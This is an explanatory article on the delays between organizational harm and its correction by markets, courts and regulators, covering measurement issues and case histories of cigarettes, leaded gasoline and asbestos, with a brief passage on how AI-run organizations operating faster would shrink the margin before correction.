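# Time Lags Between Organizational Harm and Correction by Markets, Courts and Regulators

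## What a correction lag is and how it is measured

Companies, agencies and other organizations sometimes do harm that they don't stop until someone outside makes them. For example, a manufacturer sells a toxic product, or a group of firms secretly fixes prices. The correction lag is the time from the start of a harmful practice to the point at which an outside force stops it or makes it safe. Economists, lawyers, epidemiologists and historians have all measured parts of this lag, mostly for other purposes, and their figures range from days to a century.

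### Markets, courts and regulators

A correction lag ends only when the organization changes the harmful practice. In markets, customers buy elsewhere, lenders and investors withhold capital, and the share price falls, until managers change the practice or the firm shrinks. Courts award damages to the people injured and issue injunctions ordering the organization to stop. Regulators write rules, order recalls and impose penalties. These responses are not corrections by themselves, because a company can pay damages out of its profits and keep selling, and its shares can lose a tenth of their value while its factory runs as before.

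Some controls work before anyone is hurt, such as licences, safety standards and the trials a drug must pass before sale. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, the legal economist Steven Shavell notes that regulators ordinarily assess compliance whether or not harm has occurred, while a court applying the negligence rule examines a defendant's care only after harm has occurred. A correction lag arises when harm occurs despite the earlier controls.

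The prospect of a lawsuit also makes firms careful in advance. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) models how much care they take. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm an accident would do. The socially best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h. A firm that faces only lawsuits minimizes x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where q is the chance that victims sue and y is the value of everything the firm owns. It therefore takes too little care whenever q is below 1 or the harm exceeds its assets. Shavell expects q to be low for health and environmental risks because such harm is hard to trace and often widely dispersed. A regulator can require care directly but cannot observe each firm's h, so it sets a single standard that is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most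 dangerous. Combining liability with regulation is often best.

This model does not include time. A long lag would plausibly affect q and y, since records disappear and a firm may have paid out or lost its assets by the time claims arrive.

### The four stages

Economists divided delays into stages long before anyone applied the idea to corporate harm. Milton Friedman's *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948) split the delay in a government's response to a slump into three stages: from the need for action to recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to effect. The length of each stage depends on the policy used. A tax system whose receipts fall automatically in a slump has no recognition lag, while a measure that a central bank can adopt at once may take longest to work.

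Where an organization does the harm, recognition needs splitting again, because noticing that people are ill and knowing what made them ill can be years apart. That gives four parts:

- **Detection lag:** the time until someone notices the harm.
- **Attribution lag:** the time until someone ties the harm to its cause.
- **Decision lag:** the time until a court, a regulator or enough customers decide to act.
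- **Compliance lag:** the time until the practice actually changes.

An invented floor sealant illustrates all four. The manufacturer starts selling it in January 1990. Fitters who breathe the vapour develop scarred lungs, but only after about five years. Because of this gap between exposure and injury, called the latency period, no doctor could have seen a case before 1995. In January 1997 a hospital physician publishes a report on a cluster of young floor fitters with damaged lungs, which ends a detection lag of seven years, but the physician suspects wood dust. In January 2003 a study of 4,000 fitters links the disease to the sealant, which ends an attribution lag of six years.

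Two retail chains drop the product that spring, the manufacturer's share price dips and the first fitters sue, but other shops keep selling the product. In January 2006 the regulator requires a warning label, which makes little difference in closed rooms with poor ventilation. In January 2009 it bans the ingredient, so the decision lag is six years. The manufacturer gets three years to reformulate and sells the last harmful can in January 2012. The four intervals of seven, six, six and three years add up to a correction lag of 22 years. A settlement fund for the fitters makes its last payment in January 2024.

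Real cases are less orderly, and many stop partway. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) describes the same path from the injured person's side. People first perceive an injury ("naming"), then hold someone responsible ("blaming"), then demand redress ("claiming"). Only a tiny fraction of the events that could become disputes do, in or out of court. For example, a fitter who attributes a cough to age never reaches the naming stage.

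Detection also depends on who is in a position to notice the harm. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part in detection, which did not rely on investors, auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal securities regulator. People were markedly more likely to come forward if they had access to information or stood to gain a monetary reward. Part of a detection lag may therefore be time during which somebody inside knows but has no reason to speak.

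### Which clock

The sealant's correction lag depends on which events mark its start and end. Twenty-two years is one possible figure, and the table gives the number of years for each choice.

| Clock starts at | First rule (2006) | Effective ban (2012) | Last payment (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sale (1990) | 16 | 22 | 34 |
| First warning (1997) | 9 | 15 | 27 |
| First solid proof (2003) | 3 | 9 | 21 |

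The regulator, a historian and a lawyer for the fitters agree on every date but measure different lags because they count between different events. The regulator can truthfully report that it acted within three years of solid proof. The historian counts 15 years from the first warning to the effective ban, and the lawyer counts 34 years from the first sale to the last payment.

The correction lag runs from first sale to effective ban because that is when the product is hurting people. Measuring from the first warning is better for judging how institutions acted on what they knew than for measuring the damage. Measuring from solid proof leads to disputes about what counts as solid. The first rule is a poor endpoint because it may be a label that nobody heeds. Ending at the last payment measures compensation, which can come long after the harm ends.

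Published figures differ in the same way. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, measured three intervals for one set of medicines. The median was eight years from launch to the first reported adverse reaction, six years from that report to the first withdrawal, and 18 years from launch to first withdrawal. The first two medians need not add up to the third. Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide and 179 were withdrawn in a single country, so a lag measured to the first withdrawal can end while patients elsewhere still take the drug.

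The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of 14 case histories, counts from the first credible scientific warning. Its dates for asbestos run from 1898, when a British factory inspector described the injurious effects of the dust, to 1998, when the UK government decided to ban white asbestos. The volume also covers a cholera outbreak that killed about 500 people in one London parish between 31 August and 9 September 1854. On 7 September the physician John Snow recommended disabling the Broad Street water pump, and the authorities removed its handle the next day, when the outbreak was already declining. The lag was eight days from the start of the outbreak, but five years from the pamphlet in which Snow had first argued that contaminated water spread cholera.

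Snow's case also shows that a decision need not wait for full attribution. Most experts rejected the theory that water spread cholera, and Robert Koch did not announce the discovery of the bacterium until 1884. The authorities closed the pump anyway, and a mistake would have done little more than annoy some residents. Closing an industry costs more than closing a pump. The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) attributes later delays partly to the novelty of the problems, poorly evaluated information, strong opposition from the corporate and scientific establishments, and institutions that favoured the status quo.

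### Missing cases and unfinished cases

However they define the lag, researchers can measure it only in cases they know about. If the sealant's manufacturer had switched to a cheaper, harmless solvent in 2001, the harm would have ended without a study, a lawsuit or a ban, and no list of corrected hazards would include the sealant.

*What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* (Harrington and Wei, 2017) shows that leaving out undiscovered cases does not always make the average lag too low. Cartels are groups of firms that secretly agree not to compete, and most studies find that the discovered ones lasted five to seven years on average. In the paper's model, each cartel has some chance every year of collapsing on its own and some chance of being discovered. If those chances are the same for all cartels, the discovered ones are a representative sample and their average duration is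 correct. The average is too low if some cartels are much easier to discover, because the sample then holds too many of them and discovery ends them early. It is too high if some are much more fragile, because those collapse before anyone finds them. The error was under 20 percent in most of the simulations and reached about 34 percent in one extreme case.

Researchers cannot infer from the durations of discovered cartels how many cartels are never caught. Suppose 85 percent of cartels survive each year, which implies an average life of 6.7 years. Authorities might be discovering 15 percent a year while none collapse, in which case they would eventually catch every cartel. Or they might be discovering 1 percent a year while about 14 percent collapse, in which case, on the model's simplest assumptions, some 93 percent would never be caught. The discovered cartels would have the same pattern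 of durations in both cases. Harrington and Wei also point out that a cartel's official start is usually the earliest date for which evidence exists, or a date negotiated with the defendants, so recorded start dates are probably too late.

Unfinished cases are easier to handle, because the direction of the error is known. If a lawsuit is still open, we know only how long it has lasted so far. Dropping such cases removes mostly long ones, so the measured lag comes out too short. In *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) simulated 1,000 patients with a true median time to an event of 25 units, with observation set to end before the event for about 31 percent of them. Leaving those patients out gave a median of 22.06. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method that counts each unfinished case for as long as it was observed, gave 25.09.

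The problem is worse when a case enters the data only once it has ended, which statisticians call right truncation. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from early 2020, when people infected with COVID-19 entered the records only after they had fallen ill. The estimated average time from infection to symptoms was 3.49 days without an adjustment for this and 4.69 days with one. A quarantine meant to cover 99 percent of cases would have been set at 10 days using the unadjusted estimate and 14 days using the adjusted one.

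The data on withdrawn medicines have the same defect, over decades. Onakpoya and colleagues searched for withdrawals up to December 2014, so a drug launched in 2004 could enter the data only if it was withdrawn within about ten years. The median time from launch to withdrawal was 10 years for drugs launched after 1960, compared with 18 for the whole set. The cutoff would produce some of that drop even if drug monitoring and reporting had not changed. Monitoring may well have improved too, and Onakpoya and colleagues credit better reporting.

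### Margin and AI-run organizations

How much a lag matters depends on the harm that accumulates during it, which may at some point become irreversible or intolerable. The margin is the time from when correction takes effect to that point, and it is negative if correction comes later. Suppose the fitters' lung damage becomes permanent after ten years of work with the sealant. A fitter who began in 1990 reached that point in 2000, so the ban, which took effect in 2012, had a margin of minus 12 years. For a fitter who began in 2008, the margin was plus six years.

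The same arithmetic applies to an AI-run organization, meaning a firm or agency in which AI systems make most operating decisions, regardless of which humans own it or are legally responsible for it. If the number of injuries becomes intolerable once the manufacturer has sold 25 years' worth of sealant at its normal rate, a 22-year correction lag leaves a margin of three years. A company that ran ten times as fast would reach the same volume in two and a half years, and with an unchanged lag its margin would be minus 19.5 years. The lag would probably shrink somewhat, because more people would fall ill at about the same time; Onakpoya and colleagues suggest wider exposure as one reason why reactions to newer drugs come to light sooner. But the five-year latency period would not shrink, and it is twice as long as the time available, so a system that waited for the first injuries would be too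 late even if it acted the same day.

There are several kinds of evidence on real lags, each with gaps. Case histories give the order of events and often the reasons for delay, but they over-represent famous slow cases and so cannot supply an average. Court and rulemaking records date each formal step precisely but contain much less about the years before anyone filed a case or proposed a rule. Enforcement data cover many cases, but only those that an agency found and chose to pursue. Share prices can reflect investors' reaction within days, but they don't show whether the practice stopped. Drug safety cohorts have an unusually clear starting date, though they still depend on somebody reporting a reaction. Monitoring experiments can isolate the effect of watching more closely, at least in the setting where researchers ran them. Formal models show what a delay would do under stated assumptions,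 but its actual length still has to be measured. The incidents with AI agents are so recent that any correction completed so far must have been quick.

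## Tobacco and leaded gasoline

Cigarettes and leaded gasoline are two of the best-documented cases of slow correction. Both injured people on a national scale for most of the twentieth century, but the delays came at different stages. Scientists linked cigarettes to lung cancer fairly quickly, and most of the delay came afterwards, in legislatures and courts. With leaded gasoline, linking the harm to the product took the longest, because for four decades the companies behind the lead additive paid for all the research on it.

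### Cigarettes and lung cancer, 1950 to 1964

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis, while others suspected exhaust fumes, tarred roads or tobacco. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reported a case-control study, which compares people who have a disease with similar people who don't. Between April 1948 and October 1949, interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals. For each one, they also questioned a cancer-free patient of the same sex and age group, usually in the same hospital.

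Only two of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. The odds of being a smoker were therefore 647 to 2 among the men with lung cancer and 622 to 27 among the others, which gives an odds ratio of about 14. Among the smokers, 26.0 percent of the men with lung cancer smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5 percent of the men without it.

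Interviewers who expected a link between smoking and lung cancer might have pressed the cancer patients harder about their smoking. Doll and Hill checked for this bias with 209 patients whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have lung cancer. These patients' recorded smoking habits matched those of the other patients without the disease, so the bias could not explain the result.

Wynder and Graham had published a similar American study, *Tobacco smoking as a possible etiologic factor in bronchiogenic carcinoma*, a few months earlier. Of their 605 men with lung cancer, 51.2 percent smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, compared with an estimated 19.1 percent of hospital patients of the same ages.

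Thun (2005), in *When truth is unwelcome*, counts five studies of smoking and lung cancer published within nine months. He reports relative risks of 14 and nearly 7 in the two largest, which he considers too high to dismiss as bias. Most scientists still thought the results were provocative rather than conclusive. Many doctors smoked, the study design was unfamiliar, and nobody had yet developed methods for calculating and interpreting odds ratios.

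Researchers therefore started cohort studies, which record the habits of healthy people and then track their deaths. In June 1954 Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society presented early results for 187,766 men. According to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Covering Cancer?*, the death rate from all causes was 63 percent higher among regular cigarette smokers than among men who had never smoked. Wynder and Graham had meanwhile painted tobacco tar on mice for an average of 71 weeks, and about half developed tumours.

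The industry had already replied on 4 January 1954, when the main US cigarette companies and several growers' associations bought a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers. *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (TIRC, 1954) said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and added, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." The sponsors also promised to pay for research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC).

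According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton ran this committee, whose offices were one floor below the firm's own. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that the firm's head, John Hill, had convinced the companies' chief executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. In 1960 the committee's scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, testified that it had conducted no studies of tobacco smoke. In a 1989 survey of the scientists it was funding, only one in six thought their work had anything to do with smoking and health.

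Internal documents, which came out mainly through lawsuits in the 1990s, show what company scientists wrote at the time. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a relationship between heavy smoking and lung cancer. This was short of certainty, and some executives may have sincerely expected the claim to prove false. That is harder to believe by 1958, when a British American Tobacco scientist toured laboratories in the United States and Canada and reported that all but one of the people he met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1972 a Philip Morris vice president still told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company would stop making its product if it were harmful.

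In January 1964 the US Surgeon General released a report in which an expert committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The committee could draw on 25 case-control studies with a combined odds ratio of 5.43, and on seven cohort studies in which smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, it rejected two contrary studies from the American Tobacco Company. These had compared tobacco workers with the general public, although employed people are healthier than average, and had no record of which workers smoked.

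### Lawsuits, a settlement and a judgment

About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, according to federal surveys. Congress required a mild warning label on cigarette packs from 1966 and banned broadcast advertising from 1971, but it gave no agency general power to regulate cigarettes.

Smokers started suing tobacco companies in 1954. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The second wave of tobacco litigation* reports that only about 10 or 15 of the early cases reached a verdict or ruling, all for the industry, and that most plaintiffs gave up. The companies made each case as expensive as they could, and a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds later said they had won by making the other side spend all its money. The companies could also argue both that nobody had proved the danger and that every smoker knew about it.

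On 13 June 1988 a jury awarded damages over a smoker's death for the first time. The smoker, Rose Cipollone, had died four years earlier. EBSCO's *First Monetary Damages Are Awarded to the Estate of a Cigarette Smoker* notes that the award was overturned on appeal. The Supreme Court then ruled in 1992 that the federal labelling law, which was meant to protect smokers, barred claims that companies' advertising after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings. According to the U.S. Surgeon General, the first verdict that a company paid came in a 1990s case brought by Grady Carter, a lifelong Lucky Strike smoker.

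State governments succeeded where individuals had failed. Starting in 1994, they sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, which made it much harder for the companies to argue that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. The states also had the money to keep litigating. In November 1998 the largest manufacturers settled with 46 states for an estimated $206 billion over 25 years, according to the American Museum of Tort Law's *Taking on Big Tobacco*. The companies accepted limits on advertising, dissolved their research council and opened their internal files to the public. They also raised prices, so smokers paid for much of the settlement. About 24 percent of American adults smoked in 1998.

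In 1999 the federal government sued the companies under a racketeering law. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled on 17 August 2006 that they had conspired to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. She ordered them to publish "corrective statements" in newspapers and shops and on television, cigarette packs and websites.

The companies spent over a decade disputing the wording of the court-ordered statements. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tobacco Companies to Begin Issuing Court-Ordered Statements in Tobacco Racketeering Suit* (2017), the first appeared in newspapers on 24 November 2017, which was 11 years and three months after the judgment. In 2018, about half of smokers reported seeing one in a newspaper or on television, according to the American Cancer Society's *Advances in Tobacco Control*.

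The shop signs took longer still, for reasons set out in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc. et al* (2023). In 2009 an appeals court upheld most of the judgment but set aside the signs, because the retailers who would have to display them had been given no notice or chance to object. The parties did not settle the question until 2022. When the court asked all the affected retailers for their views, nine wrote in before the hearing. Two opposed the settlement, four supported it, and three wrote about other things or sent a blank email. The signs went up in about 200,000 shops in October 2023 and came down in June 2025, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc., et al*. The objection was legally fair, but resolving it took longer than the time between the Frank Statement and the Surgeon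 General's report.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never granted it. Congress granted that authority in June 2009, when about 21 percent of adults smoked. The law lets the agency set standards for cigarettes but forbids it to ban them outright or require the removal of all nicotine.

Detection was slow because, as Doll and Hill noted, the disease developed 20 to 50 years after people took up smoking. The cigarette boom around the First World War therefore showed up clearly in death records only a generation later. Attribution then took at most 14 years, from the 1950 studies to the 1964 report. The decision stage took another 34 years if it ended with the settlement, or 45 if it ended with the FDA law. The correction lag for cigarettes themselves has not ended, since companies still sell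 them legally and they still kill people. If the harmful practice is instead the public denial that began in January 1954, the lag to the first corrective statements was almost 64 years.

### Lead in gasoline

General Motors wanted a fuel additive that would stop "knock", the premature ignition that damaged its new high-compression engines. In 1921 its chemist Thomas Midgley found that tetraethyl lead did this cheaply. He already knew that alcohol also worked. That October he had driven to an engineers' meeting in a car fueled by a blend of gasoline and 30 percent alcohol, which he praised for burning cleanly without knocking. But alcohol looked less profitable. In 1924 General Motors, the chemical firm DuPont and Standard Oil set up a company to make the lead additive and left the word "lead" out of its name, the Ethyl Corporation.

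Warnings about leaded gasoline came before it went on sale in 1923. According to the European Environment Agency's 2013 chapter on lead, a chemistry professor told the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would collect over busy streets. The Surgeon General asked whether the companies had considered the danger. Midgley replied that they had given it very serious thought, though they had no experimental data, and predicted that the average street would be free of detectable lead.

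In October 1924 a worker at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and died within days. Four more workers died that week, and another 35 showed severe neurological symptoms. At least six others died at plants run by DuPont and General Motors. Authorities in New York banned leaded gasoline. The day after the fifth Bayway death, the US Bureau of Mines published animal experiments that seemed to clear it for public use. General Motors had paid for the work, and the contract let the Ethyl Corporation comment on and approve drafts before publication.

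The Surgeon General held a conference in Washington in May 1925 that lasted less than seven hours. Industry speakers argued that the dead men had been careless and that nobody had shown any danger to the public. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson replied that the seller should have to prove the fuel safe. He predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded gasoline would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the nation should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments.

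Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. Over seven months the committee studied 252 drivers, garage staff and factory workers and found "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and asked for publicly funded studies that would follow people over time, but the Public Health Service never carried them out. Sales resumed in 1926, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and General Motors conducted and funded all the studies of the additive.

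Most of this work came from a laboratory in Cincinnati under the toxicologist Robert Kehoe, who also became a General Motors officer. Kehoe compared workers who handled the additive with workers in other jobs at the same plant and found lead in both groups. He inferred that lead was natural in the body and therefore harmless at those levels. Critics pointed out that the second group breathed the same air, so the comparison could show little about lead's effects. He then sampled farmers in a remote Mexican village, found lead in them and in their food and utensils, and drew the same conclusion. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition, ordered rival fuel sellers to stop criticizing leaded gasoline and declared it "entirely safe".

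Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth from traces of lead in rocks, challenged Kehoe. Patterson's samples kept picking up lead from the surroundings, and he set out to learn where it came from. Using ice cores, deep-sea fish and ancient bodies, he and his colleagues showed that modern people carried hundreds of times more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors. In a 1965 paper, Patterson argued that a typical level of lead was not necessarily natural or safe. The journal asked Kehoe to review the paper, and he recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it in public. Soon afterwards, Patterson lost research contracts with both the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

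General Motors then had a technical reason to oppose leaded gasoline. It had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that it would fit catalytic converters to meet new limits on exhaust pollution. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so the new cars needed unleaded fuel regardless of lead's effects on children.

The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also wanted a rule based on health, in case engineers found a substitute for platinum. It had asked the National Research Council for an independent assessment, but several panel members and advisers had ties to the oil and lead industries. The EPA did not rely on the resulting 1972 report, and the lead industry used it in public relations, as *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recounts. In December 1973 the EPA ordered a phased reduction of lead in gasoline. Ethyl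 and DuPont sued and won at first, but lost on appeal in 1976, when the court held that action under the Clean Air Act "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm".

The strongest evidence on children came three years after that ruling, when Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured lead in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children and found that those with more lead had lower intelligence scores. Needleman, whom the industry attacked, later co-wrote the European Environment Agency's chapter, so it is partly a participant's account. The blood measurements don't depend on his account. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in American gasoline fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent. The average for American children was 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976, 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000.

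The United States finished its phase-out in 1995, 72 years after leaded gasoline was first sold. Patterson's paper appeared 42 years after the first sale, the EPA's rule followed eight years later, and US sales ended 22 years after that. As with the Broad Street pump, the decision to act came before the harm had been fully attributed to its cause, though it took much longer. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021, 98 years after the first sale. Some small aircraft still burn it.

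In 2002, Scott Grosse and colleagues estimated the damage by calculating what American children had gained as their blood lead fell from the late 1970s. They multiplied the fall by the IQ points that earlier studies associated with each unit of blood lead, and then by the earnings associated with each point. The low estimate was a gain of 2.2 points, each worth 1.76 percent of lifetime earnings. With lifetime earnings worth $723,300 in present value, that is about $28,000 per child, or over $100 billion for the 3.8 million children born in a year. The high estimate was about $300 billion. The European Environment Agency cites the same totals but a larger gain of five to six points. Gasoline was not the only source of the lead, since manufacturers also removed it from food cans and house paint in the same period. But the totals leave out heart and kidney disease, and later rules could not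 restore the IQ points that exposed children had already lost.

### Who had to prove what, and who paid

Historians call what the two industries did "manufactured doubt". It depends on the burden of proof, meaning which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In 1925 leaded gasoline stayed on sale unless someone proved it dangerous, so an inconclusive study, or no study at all, helped Ethyl as much as a reassuring one. Under Henderson's rule, unanswered questions would have kept the product off the market, and Ethyl would have had good reason to pay for sound research quickly.

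Small, short studies are particularly useful to a seller who doesn't bear the burden of proof. If leaded gasoline had caused recognizable poisoning in one exposed person in 1,000 within seven months, the government's study of 252 people would have had a 78 percent chance of finding no cases, even if all of them had breathed the fumes. The study could not have detected harm that took years to appear, or that lowered a child's intelligence without making the child ill.

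The Medical Research Council in Britain and the American Cancer Society both funded research on smoking, so the tobacco companies could dispute the evidence but not prevent it. Disputing it did little to delay scientists in attributing harm to smoking, but it gave smokers, legislators and juries a reason to wait. Lead research had no comparable outside funder until the 1970s, and the evidence itself was missing. This seems to have delayed correction more effectively than the tobacco companies' disputes did. The problem was that so much of the responsibility for the subject rested with Kehoe, who correctly told a Senate hearing in 1966 that he'd had more of it than anyone else in the country.

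The usual argument for making critics prove harm is that regulators would otherwise ban harmless things. In the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged cases of regulating a risk that didn't exist. They accepted only four, including the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, which itself caused some deaths. A critic of precaution would count more, because Hansen and Tickner required high confidence that the risk was absent and excluded cases where scientists still disagreed. Their count also can't be used to estimate how often precaution goes wrong, since a ban may end the research that would have shown the product was safe.

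### How much of the doubt was real

Some of the early uncertainty was genuine, not manufactured. Doll and Hill first suspected tarred roads and car exhaust, and in their results smokers who inhaled seemed to be at no greater risk than smokers who didn't. An editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, *Cigarettes and cancer* (1950), pointed out that the lung cancer patients had inhaled slightly less often than the others. Lung cancer deaths had also risen much faster than tobacco consumption. Doll and Hill suggested that the explanation might be better diagnosis, or arsenic from insecticides used on the tobacco crop, in which case tobacco itself might have been harmless. A careful reader in 1950 could reasonably have asked for cohort studies.

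That defence weakens as the cohort results come in, and it fails after 1964. Philip Morris first acknowledged the medical consensus on its website in October 1999, and months later told the Securities and Exchange Commission that this was not an admission that cigarettes cause illness. But smoking would not have ended in 1964 even if the companies had been honest, because nicotine is addictive and people gave up slowly even when they knew the risk. About 80 percent of British men smoked in 1950, and just under 30 percent still did in 2005, according to *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005). Nobody can say with much precision how many of those years of smoking were due to the industry's campaign.

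The technical excuse is better for lead than for tobacco. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* explains that laboratories could not widely measure small amounts of lead until the late 1960s and early 1970s. Even a well-funded, independent Public Health Service might therefore have missed the effects on children in 1930. But with the methods it had, it could have followed garage workers for ten years, as the 1926 committee asked, and compared them with people who were not breathing exhaust.

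## Asbestos and opioid marketing

Cancers caused by asbestos usually appear 20 to 40 years after a worker first breathes the dust. A ten-year study of asbestos workers would therefore have missed most of them, although a study of that length might have revealed the harm from leaded gasoline in garage workers. A regulator who waits for proof of asbestos cancers acts decades late. OxyContin, a prescription opioid painkiller, could kill within hours, and doctors and police noticed the problem about four years after its launch. The delay came later, in linking the deaths to the manufacturer's marketing and deciding how to respond.

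### Asbestos warnings, 1898 to 1964

Lucy Deane, the British factory inspector who warned about asbestos dust in 1898, also explained why the danger was easy to miss. She remarked that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive on it (quoted in Gee and Greenberg, *Asbestos*, in the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume). Only comparative death rates could show what had happened to the other workers, and she had neither the time nor the opportunity to collect them.

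In 1899 the London physician Montague Murray saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with diseased lungs. The man said he was the only survivor of the ten people who had worked in his room. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that employers now took considerable trouble to keep the dust down. The inquiry did not check the other reported deaths and left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases. The same year, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work.

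By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were declining to cover asbestos workers. This market response came 13 years before the first regulation, but it did not reduce the dust in the factories.

The first health study of asbestos workers appeared in 1930. E. R. A. Merewether, a medical inspector of factories, and C. W. Price, an engineer who specialized in dust control, examined 363 British asbestos workers for asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. About a quarter had it. None of those with less than four years in the job were affected, compared with 66 percent of those with 20 years or more. Such a steep rise is hard to explain except by the dust. The true rates were probably higher, since the study covered only current workers and missed those who had left because they were ill.

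Britain responded within a year with rules on dust control, medical checks and compensation. But the rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities brought just two prosecutions under them between 1931 and 1968. People who cut, sprayed or stripped asbestos on building sites and in shipyards had no such protection.

The evidence on cancer took another generation to emerge. In 1955 Richard Doll reported that men who had worked for at least 20 years in a Rochdale asbestos factory had about ten times the expected rate of lung cancer. The factory's directors had tried to stop publication. In South Africa, the pathologist Christopher Wagner and colleagues investigated 47 people with mesothelioma, a rare tumour of the membrane around the lungs or the abdominal organs, and found that all but two had earlier been in contact with asbestos. Some had only played on waste dumps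 as children, and a few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease.

The New York physician Irving Selikoff noticed that 15 of 17 patients from one asbestos plant had asbestos diseases. The company refused to open its records, so he used those of the insulation workers' union. *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia* (1964), by Selikoff, Churg and Hammond, traced deaths through 1962 among the 632 men on the union's rolls at the end of 1942. Forty-five had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with the six or seven expected from death rates for American men in general. Of 392 insulators examined after at least 20 years of exposure, 339 had asbestosis.

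Smoking could not explain the result. If half of American men smoked and smokers had ten times the risk of non-smokers, a workforce of only smokers would have had just 1.8 times the average lung cancer rate. By the end of 1964, most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma as well.

### Why deaths rise after use stops

Suppose a factory hires 100 new workers every year from 1950 to 1979, and one in ten of them dies of mesothelioma exactly 40 years after starting. The first deaths come in 1990 and the last in 2019, for a total of 300. If a regulator closes the factory at the end of 1979, ten years before anyone dies, it prevents none of these deaths and saves only the people who would have started later.

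Latency periods vary, but the risk of mesothelioma rises steeply with time. *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers* (Peto, Seidman and Selikoff, 1982) found that the death rate rose roughly with the 3.2 power of the time since first exposure. A worker's annual risk is therefore about nine times as high after 40 years as after 20, even if the worker left the trade long before. Deaths decline only once most of the exposed generation has died from any cause.

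In Britain, annual deaths from mesothelioma rose from 153 in 1968 to about 2,500 in the mid-2010s, according to the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. By then, more than 15 years had passed since the country banned the last type of asbestos. Once a person has inhaled enough fibres, the harm is irreversible long before any symptom, so a correction made only after symptoms appear comes too late to prevent that harm.

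Latency also weakened each new piece of evidence. The Rochdale factory had reduced its dust since the workers in Doll's study started there, and in 1964 a paper by its company doctor and others suggested that the factory might have eliminated the danger completely. Murray had made much the same argument in 1906. Nobody could test the 1964 claim until the newer workers had been there for at least 20 years, and by then the factory would have changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna".

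The Dutch government expected 52,600 asbestos victims between 1969 and 2030. A consultant for Greenpeace Netherlands, which was campaigning on the issue, estimated that about 34,000 of them would have been spared if the country had banned asbestos in 1965, by which time experts had accepted the evidence on mesothelioma, instead of in 1993. That is about 1,200 people for each year of delay. The estimate assumes that builders could have switched to other materials in 1965. For many uses they could have, since American oil refineries were already using mineral wool for insulation in the 1940s.

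### Bans in Europe and the United States

France banned asbestos in 1997, and in 1999 the European Union required its member states to do the same by 2005. Canada, a major exporter, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the French ban was an illegal trade barrier. It lost in 2000 and again on appeal in 2001. The WTO's Appellate Body held that a country need not quantify the risk and may rely on respected scientists even if they are in the minority.

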